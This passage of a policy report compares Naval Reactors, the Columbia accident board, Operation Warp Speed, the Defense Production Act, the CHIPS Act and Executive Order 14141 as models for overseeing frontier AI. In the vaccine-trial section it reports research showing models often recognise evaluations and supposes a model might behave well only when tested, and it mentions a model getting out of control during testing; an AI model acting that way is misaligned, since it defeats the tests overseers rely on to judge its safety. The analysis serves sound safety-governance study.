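Senior officers usually change jobs every two or three years, so many have moved on before the results of a rushed decision appear. The director's eight-year term makes that less likely. The director is also responsible for disposal, and so has a reason to care about the end of a reactor's life as well as its delivery date. Because the director answers to both the Navy and Energy Secretaries, a Navy Secretary impatient for a submarine cannot dismiss the director unless the Energy Secretary agrees.

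The arrangement is unusually hard to undo. Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984 and restated it in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps it in force "until changed by law", so a president cannot cancel it with another order. Within the Department of Energy, the director now holds the title of Deputy Administrator and keeps every responsibility in the order (the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*).

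The Navy and Congress, not the director, set the capacity target by deciding how many ships to build. Other managers are responsible for each ship's cost and schedule.

### A record without a reactor accident

Most of the figures for the programme's safety record come from the Navy itself. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, counted more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident, but gave no source. Naval Reactors has since reported its own total as above 7,000.

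The programme has had some outside checks. It has asked the NRC and the ACRS to review new designs, though it does not need a licence from them. In 1991 auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined the programme's laboratories and other shore sites and judged their safety practices adequate.

A record with no accidents still leaves the true accident rate uncertain. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/N. A clean record over 7,000 reactor-years therefore cannot rule out a rate of one accident per 2,300 reactor-years or so. At that rate, a fleet of a hundred reactors, about the size of the Navy's, would have an accident roughly every 23 years.

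The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, the *Thresher* with 129 people aboard and the *Scorpion* with 99. Navy investigators thought flooding had probably shut down the *Thresher*'s reactor, leaving the crew without the power to surface. The loss does not count as a reactor accident because the reactor did not release dangerous radiation.

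### The Columbia board's comparison with NASA

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage during the flight asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without evidence that might have proved it. The Columbia board thought the burden should have been on managers to show that the shuttle was safe.

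After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office, and NASA did so within months. But the programmes still funded most of the safety staff who checked them. GAO pointed this out in 1990, and the board investigating the loss of *Columbia* found the same problem in 2003. The managers of the Shuttle Program controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. Waivers covered more than 3,200 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

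The board held up three organisations as models, including Naval Reactors. The board was worried about concentrated authority and Naval Reactors has a single director, but the board said it admired the programme's separation from the people who have to deliver ships on time. The director's engineers own the technical requirements, and a shipbuilding manager who wants to depart from one has to ask them. One of the investigators called this a balance of power that had worked well in the Navy, according to a transcript in the Department of Energy's archive.

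The board also liked how Naval Reactors handles disagreement and preserves knowledge. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers must examine the proposal critically themselves. Contractors send formal written recommendations instead of slides. Staff record the reason for every technical requirement. Since 1996 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters.

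The board recommended that NASA:

- create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's standards, with sole power to grant waivers and to decide what counts as an anomaly;
- have that authority verify that each shuttle was ready to launch;
- fund it from headquarters and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule;
- put all the shuttle's safety staff under the headquarters safety office, with a separate budget;
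- reorganise the office that was supposed to integrate the shuttle's parts, which had left out the orbiter itself.

The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told a congressional hearing that he wanted this in the agency's structure because he did not want to depend on senior managers stepping in at the last moment once cost and schedule pressures returned, SpaceNews reported. The director of Naval Reactors testified at the same hearing.

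The comparison has weaknesses as evidence. The board chose organisations because they had succeeded and did not look for failures with the same structure. Gehman was himself a retired admiral. The board also used the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force, as a model. It credited these independent checks for a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the two groups may have flown different rockets with different amounts of experience behind them.

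NASA staff began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, six months before the Columbia accident, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003). After the accident, NASA created a technical authority under its chief engineer, but the next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, still shed a large piece of foam.

### Vaccines before the trial results

The federal government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its goal was to produce 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The coordinating team backed six companies and three vaccine technologies because it expected some candidates to fail.

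A vaccine maker normally waits for good trial results before it manufactures on a large scale, since doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. Under Warp Speed, companies started during the trials, and the government took on much of the financial risk. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) compared the contracts, which divided that risk in different ways. The government agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Moderna, which needed cash sooner, received payments for reaching production milestones. It could earn an extra $3 a dose on its first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021.

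That bonus, worth up to $300 million, is the kind of reward for speed that is risky under the multitask model. But neither Moderna nor the Warp Speed team could authorise the vaccine. The FDA made that decision, even though it is part of HHS, one of the departments in charge of production.

The FDA's independence came under pressure that autumn. Before it would consider emergency authorisation, it wanted at least half of a trial's participants to have been followed for two months or more after their last dose. The rule made authorisation before the November presidential election practically impossible, and White House officials delayed the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the criterion anyway, in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the guidance.

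The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Both had shown about 95 percent efficacy, with about two months of monitoring for side effects. GAO concluded that development had generally followed traditional practice on a compressed timetable. Some companies combined trial phases or ran animal studies alongside human trials, but all collected initial safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

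One later episode shows that the separate regulator mattered. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions contaminated a batch of vaccine for Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, that was enough for about 15 million doses. The Defense Department had lent quality-control staff to the plant because Emergent could not hire enough. None of the contaminated vaccine reached the public, because the FDA had not yet cleared the plant.

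On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after monitoring after its release found a rare and severe kind of blood clot in six of the nearly seven million Americans who had received it. At a rate of about one case per million, the expected number of cases in a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people is 0.02, so even a much longer follow-up would probably have missed the problem.

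### Doses promised and doses delivered

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| First doses by January 2021 | First vaccinations on 14 December 2020 |
| 300 million doses in total | 63.7 million released by 31 January 2021; 226 million by 29 March |
| 200 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by 31 March 2021 | 63.7 million by 31 January; most of the 226 million by 29 March, the rest being Janssen's |

The figures come from GAO's two reports, which count a dose as released once it has passed quality checks. By the end of January, the companies had released about a fifth of the 300 million doses. Output then rose from an average of 8 million a week to 24 million between late February and late March. At the higher rate, the total would have passed 300 million in about the third week of April.

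Health workers could not give the doses quite that fast. By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million, and they had reported giving 147.8 million. State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. The coordinating team had put more effort into production than into the last stage of delivery, a common mistake when the target is capacity.

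Backing several companies worked. By April 2021 the government had contracted for 1.2 billion doses, including 500 million from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an American authorisation at that point. The other three companies still expected to supply 487 million doses by the end of May, enough for every adult in the country.

### Priority orders and the Defense Production Act

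Warp Speed obtained scarce supplies through the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that three parts of the law, called titles, are still in use.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize certain government contracts. Suppose a sterile filter company has a long queue of customers. The government puts a priority rating on its contract with a vaccine maker, and the vaccine maker passes the rating on when it orders filters. The filter company must then fill that order ahead of any unrated orders that would delay it. Section 707 of the Act protects the company from lawsuits by the customers it keeps waiting.

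Title III of the Defense Production Act funds new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and purchase commitments. Title I can only move an order up the queue, so relieving a shortage that affects everyone requires Title III or other funding.

Title VII contains definitions, the Act's expiry date and several other powers, including one to demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order requiring developers of very large AI models to report their plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

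By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. Most of the companies told GAO the ratings helped keep materials coming. But Janssen warned that ratings for several vaccine makers at once could cause shortages of other life-saving medicines and encourage stockpiling. Officials in the partnership reported that the ratings were starting to crowd out other producers, including makers of seasonal flu vaccine. HHS replied that worldwide demand was the main cause.

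Rated orders for AI memory chips would probably have a similar effect on carmakers and medical device firms, which already compete for these chips. The orders would also reach only part of the supply chain, since American law cannot require factories in Taiwan or South Korea to fill them first.

Neither title requires anyone to check whether the product is safe. The FDA checked the vaccines under a different law. A president who used the Act to speed up data centres, as some have proposed, would need a separate safety check.

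The Act's current legal status is somewhat unclear. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 but let it lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably place new orders under existing ones (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). A December 2025 defence law moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

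The White House appears to believe that the Defense Production Act is still in force. On 22 October 2026, President Trump used it to open up federal finance for oil production and refining (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, 2026). The most likely explanation is a stopgap law of 2 September that extended various expiring powers until 11 December (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). If so, renewing the Act joins the crowded year-end agenda described in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act for five years and set conditions that the president must meet before using Title I (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

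Critics object that the Act has few limits left. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" so far that the Act has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The October memorandum supports the critics' objection, because it waived the usual requirements for a separate written finding and a notice to Congress before each use of the money, according to National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA* (2026). An AI programme that relied on the Act could expand with little outside review of its spending, let alone of its safety.

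### What an AI programme could use as a trial

Pfizer's trial shows what an agreed endpoint looks like. The company specified in advance that it would count participants who fell ill with confirmed Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose. There were 170 such cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

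The FDA had told companies months earlier that it expected at least 50 percent efficacy, so even people who wanted the vaccine to fail could see that it had passed.

The nearest equivalent for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, is a trial of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI described one in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024). It asked 100 biology experts and students to research the steps in making a biological weapon. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had settled how large a difference would be dangerous. Companies have since written their own thresholds, but these differ between companies. GPT-4 itself is now long out of date.

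Unlike a virus in a vaccine trial, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model that can recognise a test could, in principle, behave well only during the test.

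Warp Speed's strategy of backing several companies does not suit frontier AI well either, because one dangerous model can do harm even if all the others are safe. Suppose each of six vaccines has an even chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is 1 in 64, and one success is enough to end the shortage. If six companies each build a frontier model, and each model independently has a 90 percent chance of being safe to release, the chance that all six are safe is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.

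Operation Warp Speed's practice of building before the results are in may carry over better to AI. A government could pay for data centres while testers examine the models that will run there, much as the US government paid for vaccine doses that might have gone to waste. If chips have a useful life of five years, leaving them idle for two months while testing finishes wastes about 3 percent of it. They would not be idle, though, because the operator could run older models until then.

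Unauthorised vaccine in a warehouse cannot hurt anyone, but a finished model can do harm before its release if someone steals it or if it gets out of control during testing. An AI programme would therefore need to make some safety decisions before training, without a finished model to test. A data centre that can run an approved model can usually run an unapproved one too.

In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed that developers should have to prove to an FDA-style regulator that a model is safe, with approval points before release and monitoring afterwards. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identified several problems with applying this approach to AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The regulated product is hard to define when developers keep modifying a model and other companies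 build on it. The possible harms are also so uncertain that regulators may not know what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether, and they thought better testing methods could make it more workable.

### Known failures and unknown ones

Naval Reactors has a better understanding of its hazards. Its engineers can work out how much heat a reactor produces after shutdown and what happens if the coolant escapes, and they can estimate the worst damage to the plant, the crew and the surroundings. The AEC dispute over emergency cooling showed that such calculations can be badly uncertain, but everyone involved agreed on which accident they were worried about.

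No comparable theory lets an engineer look at a frontier model's weights and list the ways it could fail. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), proposes four things a developer could argue instead: that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being dangerous, or that other AI systems people have reason to trust judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve.

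The Naval Reactors approach is more promising for security. At least some of the ways to steal an AI model are known, such as an insider copying the weights, an intruder breaking into the network, or a supplier tampering with equipment. One director with a long term in office and control from design to disposal could set and enforce rules against these threats for a group of government data centres.

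The nuclear navy is one of what researchers call high-reliability organisations. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that organisations using AI for high-risk work need to operate the same way, for instance by looking constantly for small failures and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem. He thought that an organisation that cannot meet this standard should not use AI for such work.

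Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was more doubtful about autonomous weapons in *Army of None* (2018). He examined the Navy's submarine safety programme and agreed that it had worked. But he argued that high reliability depends on people who have long experience of a system in familiar conditions and can adapt to surprises. An autonomous weapon in a war would meet unfamiliar conditions with no one able to adapt. His objection is weaker for a frontier model inside a laboratory, where researchers can watch it and switch it off, than for a model that millions of people use in ways its developer never tried.

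The Columbia board's rule about waivers can be applied to AI without a theory of how models fail. A company that sets a safety test for its models will sooner or later have a model that fails it just before a planned release. Under the board's rule, the managers responsible for the release could not waive the test themselves. They would have to ask someone whose budget and career did not depend on the release date, and who would expect them to show that the model was safe.

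## The CHIPS Act: subsidies for chip factories and the conditions attached

Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US Commerce Department pays companies that accept certain conditions to build chip factories in the United States. The department can waive many of these conditions. In August 2025 it released Intel, which had won the largest grant, from most of its obligations in exchange for shares in the company. The conditions that remained were mainly those Congress had written into the law, which the department could not waive.

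### From a national goal to a contract

Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Congress later set aside $3.5 billion of the factory money for Secure Enclave, which supplies chips to the military and intelligence agencies. The law told the department to fill gaps in the domestic supply chain but did not say how many chips the country should make. The department itself estimated that the projects it funds will raise the American share of leading-edge logic chip manufacturing from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). Logic chips process data, and AI processors are among the most advanced. The European Union's target is also 20 percent by 2030, but for its share of all chip production.

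The CHIPS Program Office, a new office within the department, turned this goal into contracts:

1. From February 2023 companies applied with construction plans, customer lists, finances and supply chain maps. The office received 103 applications.
2. Officials scored them on six criteria, giving most weight to economic and national security. They signed non-binding preliminary terms with the companies they favoured.
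3. They checked those companies' claims in detail and negotiated the final contract, including its amount and a schedule of milestones.
4. The company built with its own money and sent in proof of each milestone, and the office then reimbursed it.

Each award was supposed to be just large enough to make the project worth building. A company could ask for more by understating its expected profits, so the office negotiated "upside sharing" for 27 of the first 40 projects. If profits rose far above the company's forecast, the company would owe the government a share.

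The contracts use three kinds of date. Suppose a company expects to install its equipment by June 2027, the due date for that milestone is June 2028, and the clawback date for the whole factory is June 2030. If the company misses the first date, there is no penalty. If it misses the second, it loses the payment for that milestone. If the factory is unfinished in June 2030, the department may demand back what it has already paid.

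GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the department had awarded $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects by July 2026. By April, it had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the awards made by then. Intel received $7.9 billion of that, largely under its renegotiated terms. Excluding Intel, the department had paid out about 22 percent. Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates, and 125 milestones were still in progress. One leading-edge factory, TSMC's first in Phoenix, was complete by June 2025, but TSMC had started building it before the Act passed. GAO did not measure market share, so the 20 percent is still a forecast.

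### Conditions and who could enforce them

Congress wrote two national security conditions, known as guardrails, into the law. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not materially expand chip manufacturing in a country of concern such as China or Russia, with some exceptions. It also may not do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. If a recipient breaks either rule, the Commerce Department can recover the full award plus interest, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*.

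The department's final rule defines a material expansion as added space or production lines that raise an existing factory's capacity by more than 5 percent. That wording seemed to leave out new factories, so the department published a correction in the Federal Register to include them. It also dropped a proposal to restrict deals worth $100,000 or more and exempted joint research already under way, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported.

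The table sets out the main conditions and what became of them in Intel's contract.

| Condition | The department's remedy | Intel after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach milestones by their due dates | Withhold the payment | Removed |
| Finish the project by the clawback date | Recover earlier payments | Removed |
| Share unexpectedly high profits | Collect its share | Removed |
| Carry out workforce policies | Withhold workforce funding | Removed, unless the law requires them |
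| No material expansion in countries of concern | Recover the award | Kept |
| No restricted research or licensing with foreign entities of concern | Recover the award | Kept |
| No award money for dividends or share buybacks | Recover the award | Kept |

The Commerce Department holds all these remedies, and all of them involve money. It could stop paying for a factory, but the contract gave it no power to shut one down. It also has to notice a breach before it can use any of them. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports that GAO auditors found the department relied mainly on risk documents written before it made the awards and did not maintain fraud-risk profiles specific to the programme.

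Other security measures had less force. Officials examined applicants' foreign ties, suppliers and cybersecurity when choosing projects. Some contracts encourage companies to share intelligence with the FBI but do not require it. Export controls are fully enforceable, but they come from separate laws and apply to chip companies whether or not they take a subsidy.

### Renegotiation in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to repeal the Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to bring factories back to the United States, but Congress kept it. On 31 March Trump created the US Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department, to run the CHIPS Program Office and negotiate better deals than President Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

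The median award had been 14.2 percent of projected capital spending, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June that a subsidy of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC's and Micron's subsidies both fell below 4 percent because the companies promised to invest more. The government therefore saved nothing, and it gave Micron another $275 million.

In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told the program office to remove "extraneous" policy requirements from CHIPS-funded projects and left the department to decide which requirements those were. By April 2026, 14 companies had amended their contracts. Nine of them changed their workforce terms, including by dropping requirements to provide childcare.

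The department was also adding its own condition, as it now considered how much equity a company would give it. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave it $277 million in equity for a $277 million grant, which made the grant a purchase of shares.

### Intel, from grant to shares

Intel's November 2024 award was for up to $7.865 billion. It covered six projects in four states and included $1.86 billion for Oregon and $1.5 billion for a new site in Ohio. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. Its revenues were falling, and it needed the rest sooner than its milestones allowed.

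On 7 August Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his business ties to China. Eleven days later the department proposed exchanging the funding for shares, and on 22 August Intel signed. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date sets out two payments:

- $5.695 billion left over from the factory grant, for 274.6 million shares;
- $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave work, for up to 158.7 million shares, which Intel placed in escrow and releases as it receives the money.

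The price was $8.87 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, or $20.47 each, which was below the market price. With the $2.2 billion already paid, the government's total comes to about $11.1 billion for what Intel called a 9.9 percent stake.

The deal closed on 27 August. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date records that Intel received the $5.695 billion and certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Under the amended contract, the department accepted that spending as completion of all six projects and stopped requiring reports on the old milestones. One of the six projects was the Ohio factory, which Intel had postponed from 2026 to 2030 and said it might cancel if it could not find more customers.

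Intel no longer has a contractual duty to build factories, but the deal gives it one reason to stay in chipmaking. If it stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the share price of $65.76 on 30 October 2026, that right would be worth about $11 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

The government's stake in Intel has done well as an investment. GAO valued it at $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026. By the end of October, after a bad earnings forecast, all 433.3 million shares were worth about $28.5 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion*. Both figures include shares still in escrow. But a rising share price is poor evidence that the public got its factories. Intel's next Arizona factory is not expected to open before 2028.

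The government is formally a passive owner. It has no board seat and must usually vote as the board recommends, but it seems to have more influence in practice. When Intel wanted to sell $20 billion of new shares in August 2026, Tan contacted Lutnick, who approved the plan, according to a Semafor report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*.

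The deal's legality is also unclear. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find it unauthorised. Of the agencies that now hold company shares, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to do so, according to a Fortune report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*.

An Intel shareholder is also suing over how the government obtained the stake. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, his complaint cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned that refusing could have consequences the lawyer could not predict. These claims are still only one side's case. A Los Angeles Times opinion column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), treats the deal as extortion.

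The Commerce Department now gains when Intel's shares rise, but it would also have to penalise Intel if the company expanded in China. This conflict is a milder version of the dual mandate that caused trouble at the AEC.

### Do conditions slow construction?

The journalist Ezra Klein made the best-known case against extra conditions in a 2023 *New York Times* column on what he called "everything-bagel liberalism". He argued that chip factories already cost more to build in America than in Asia, and that a government that also asks for childcare, diverse suppliers and community investment may end up with fewer factories. Even reasonable-sounding requests add work, because someone has to write, negotiate and check a plan for each one.

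Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under Biden, argued that the childcare requirement would help get factories built because the industry needed more workers and many parents could not take the jobs without childcare. A broader defence of such conditions is that companies receiving billions from taxpayers should give the public something beyond a factory they may have wanted to build anyway. The Congressional Research Service says that using fewer criteria could speed up reviews but raise risks and weaken accountability.

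It also collected the reasons companies and local reports gave for delays:

| Factory | Production planned for | Later plan | Reasons given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first in Arizona | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install the equipment |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding |
| TSMC, second in Arizona | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain funding, then strong AI demand |
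| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak customer demand |
| Amkor, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site after local objections, or larger plans |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Labour and supply shortages, wetlands review |

None of these reasons involves a childcare plan or a profit-sharing clause. The strongest evidence for Klein's argument is indirect. The department signed its first preliminary terms 16 months after the Act passed and its first final award nine months later, and both Samsung and TSMC postponed production while they waited. The extra criteria probably lengthened the wait, but so did setting up a new office and negotiating multibillion-dollar contracts, and the record does not show how much delay each caused.

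The labour shortages lend some support to Raimondo's argument, although childcare would not have produced the specialist installers TSMC lacked. Dropping conditions has not obviously helped, since Micron announced its delay in November 2025, after the renegotiations had begun.

Changing the terms midway also causes delays. The department cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards to match the new administration's priorities. For the planned national chip research centre alone, GAO counted at least two years of lost planning time and $64.1 million in costs. Packaging is one of the bottlenecks in AI chip supply, and one company in the advanced packaging programme kept completing milestones for ten months without being paid, then stopped work.

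A safety condition would therefore probably do the least harm if it were easy to check and fixed before companies applied, like the 5 percent limit on expansion. A promise that each company negotiates separately takes longer to agree on and is easier for the next administration to bargain away.

### The chip's buyer is outside the contract

Suppose TSMC's Phoenix plant makes a processor for Nvidia. Nvidia sells it to a cloud company, which rents it to an AI developer, and the developer's model helps a customer break into a hospital's network. TSMC may still have met every condition of its award. The Commerce Department has no CHIPS contract with the developer, and TSMC cannot know what its chips will run three years after they leave the factory.

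The department could in theory require a subsidised factory to sell only to buyers who accept safety duties and pass them on to their own customers. But even if the 20 percent forecast comes true, most leading-edge chips will come from factories abroad, and careless buyers could order from those. The threat of losing the subsidy is also fairly weak for a company like TSMC, whose award covers less than 4 percent of its planned investment. (Biden's order on federal land for data centres worked from the buyer's end and asked developers to use some American-made chips.)

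The department has already awarded 89 percent of the available factory money. The larger subsidy is now a tax credit worth 35 percent of qualifying capital costs, for factories that start construction before the end of 2026. Congress set the credit's terms in tax law, so the program office can't bargain over them. New obligations on chipmakers would need new money or a new law.

### Duties attached to the chip

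Congress is closer to imposing a requirement that would apply to a chip wherever it goes. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs that their products had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

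The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 is looser than the location verification its supporters describe. It does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and the Commerce Secretary can waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would be enough if the Commerce Department accepted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive.

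The strictest option uses a signal from the chip to check its location. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply 5 milliseconds after sending the challenge, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slowing the reply would only make a smuggled chip look farther away. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key onto a machine in Singapore.

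The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

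The bill is not yet law. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a related measure removed from that year's bill. That measure, the Gain AI Act, would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could.

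Location checks would help the government enforce export controls and could give it a better count of the chips abroad, but they would not reveal what a chip is computing. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it or it were running a dangerous model. The committee's text covers only chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not apply to the chips in America's largest AI data centres.

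## Executive Order 14141: federal land for data centres in return for safety commitments

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land to companies to build large AI data centres, and to include lease conditions on power supply, American-made chips, security and the testing of AI models. Lease conditions can address model safety more directly than conditions on a grant to a chip factory, because the company that signs the lease controls the building where the models run.

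President Trump revoked the order 190 days later, before the Energy Department had asked for bids on the sites it later offered. The department still wants data centres on its land but does not appear to have published any conditions about the AI models in them.

### From site selection to a lease

The order concerned "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to develop a model about as good as the best of its time. Section 4 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), set this timetable:

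1. By 28 February 2025, the Defense and Energy Departments would each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible. They would favour land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity, away from protected waters and polluted air, and close to communities that wanted a data centre.
2. By 31 March, after checking that they had legal authority to lease the sites, they would open a competition lasting no more than 30 days.
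3. By 30 June, they would announce the winners and settle the framework for leases.
4. By the end of 2025, federal agencies would aim to issue every permit needed for construction.
5. Companies would aim to start building by 1 January 2026 and to run at full capacity by 31 December 2027.

Applicants had to submit plans for financing, building and eventually dismantling the site, and a description of the AI training they meant to do there. They also had to propose security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter.

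The departments would then judge the bids on sixteen criteria, including financing, energy and water efficiency, labour standards, experience and the effect on competition. Two others were the applicant's safety and security measures and its management's ability to govern the work soundly. The order gave the criteria no weights and set no minimum score, so a bid with mediocre security could in principle have won because of its financing and speed.

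### The lease terms

The government offered land, quicker permits and help with grid connections, but no subsidy. Winning companies would pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new power lines and dismantling the facilities.

The leases would require companies to follow security standards for buildings, computer systems, supply chains and model weights. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would help choose among existing standards and write new guidelines for frontier training. The Defense Department had a year to issue stricter rules for protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules as far as the law allowed.

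Companies would have to report who was financing both the data centre and the models running in it. Either Secretary could require them to limit a particular investor's role on national security grounds. This power was one of the firmest in the order because the Secretaries could use it without first needing a test result or an accident.

The clean power term was demanding because a company had to secure enough new clean generation to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. For example, a data centre drawing a steady 1,000 megawatts uses 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. A large enough solar farm could generate that total in ten hours of sunshine, but the company would still need batteries or another clean source to supply 14,000 megawatt-hours over the other fourteen hours. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

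The term on American chips was looser. AI developers that owned and operated a data centre had to buy, as far as practicable, an "appropriate share" of their leading-edge logic chips, by value, from American factories. They could instead submit a plan for getting American chips approved for use in their data centres. The Secretaries would decide what share was appropriate. The term would have given the factories subsidised under the CHIPS Act some extra customers, but it did not cover memory chips, and it probably would not have applied to a property company that rented its data centre to an AI developer.

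### Dates for capacity and cooperation on evaluation

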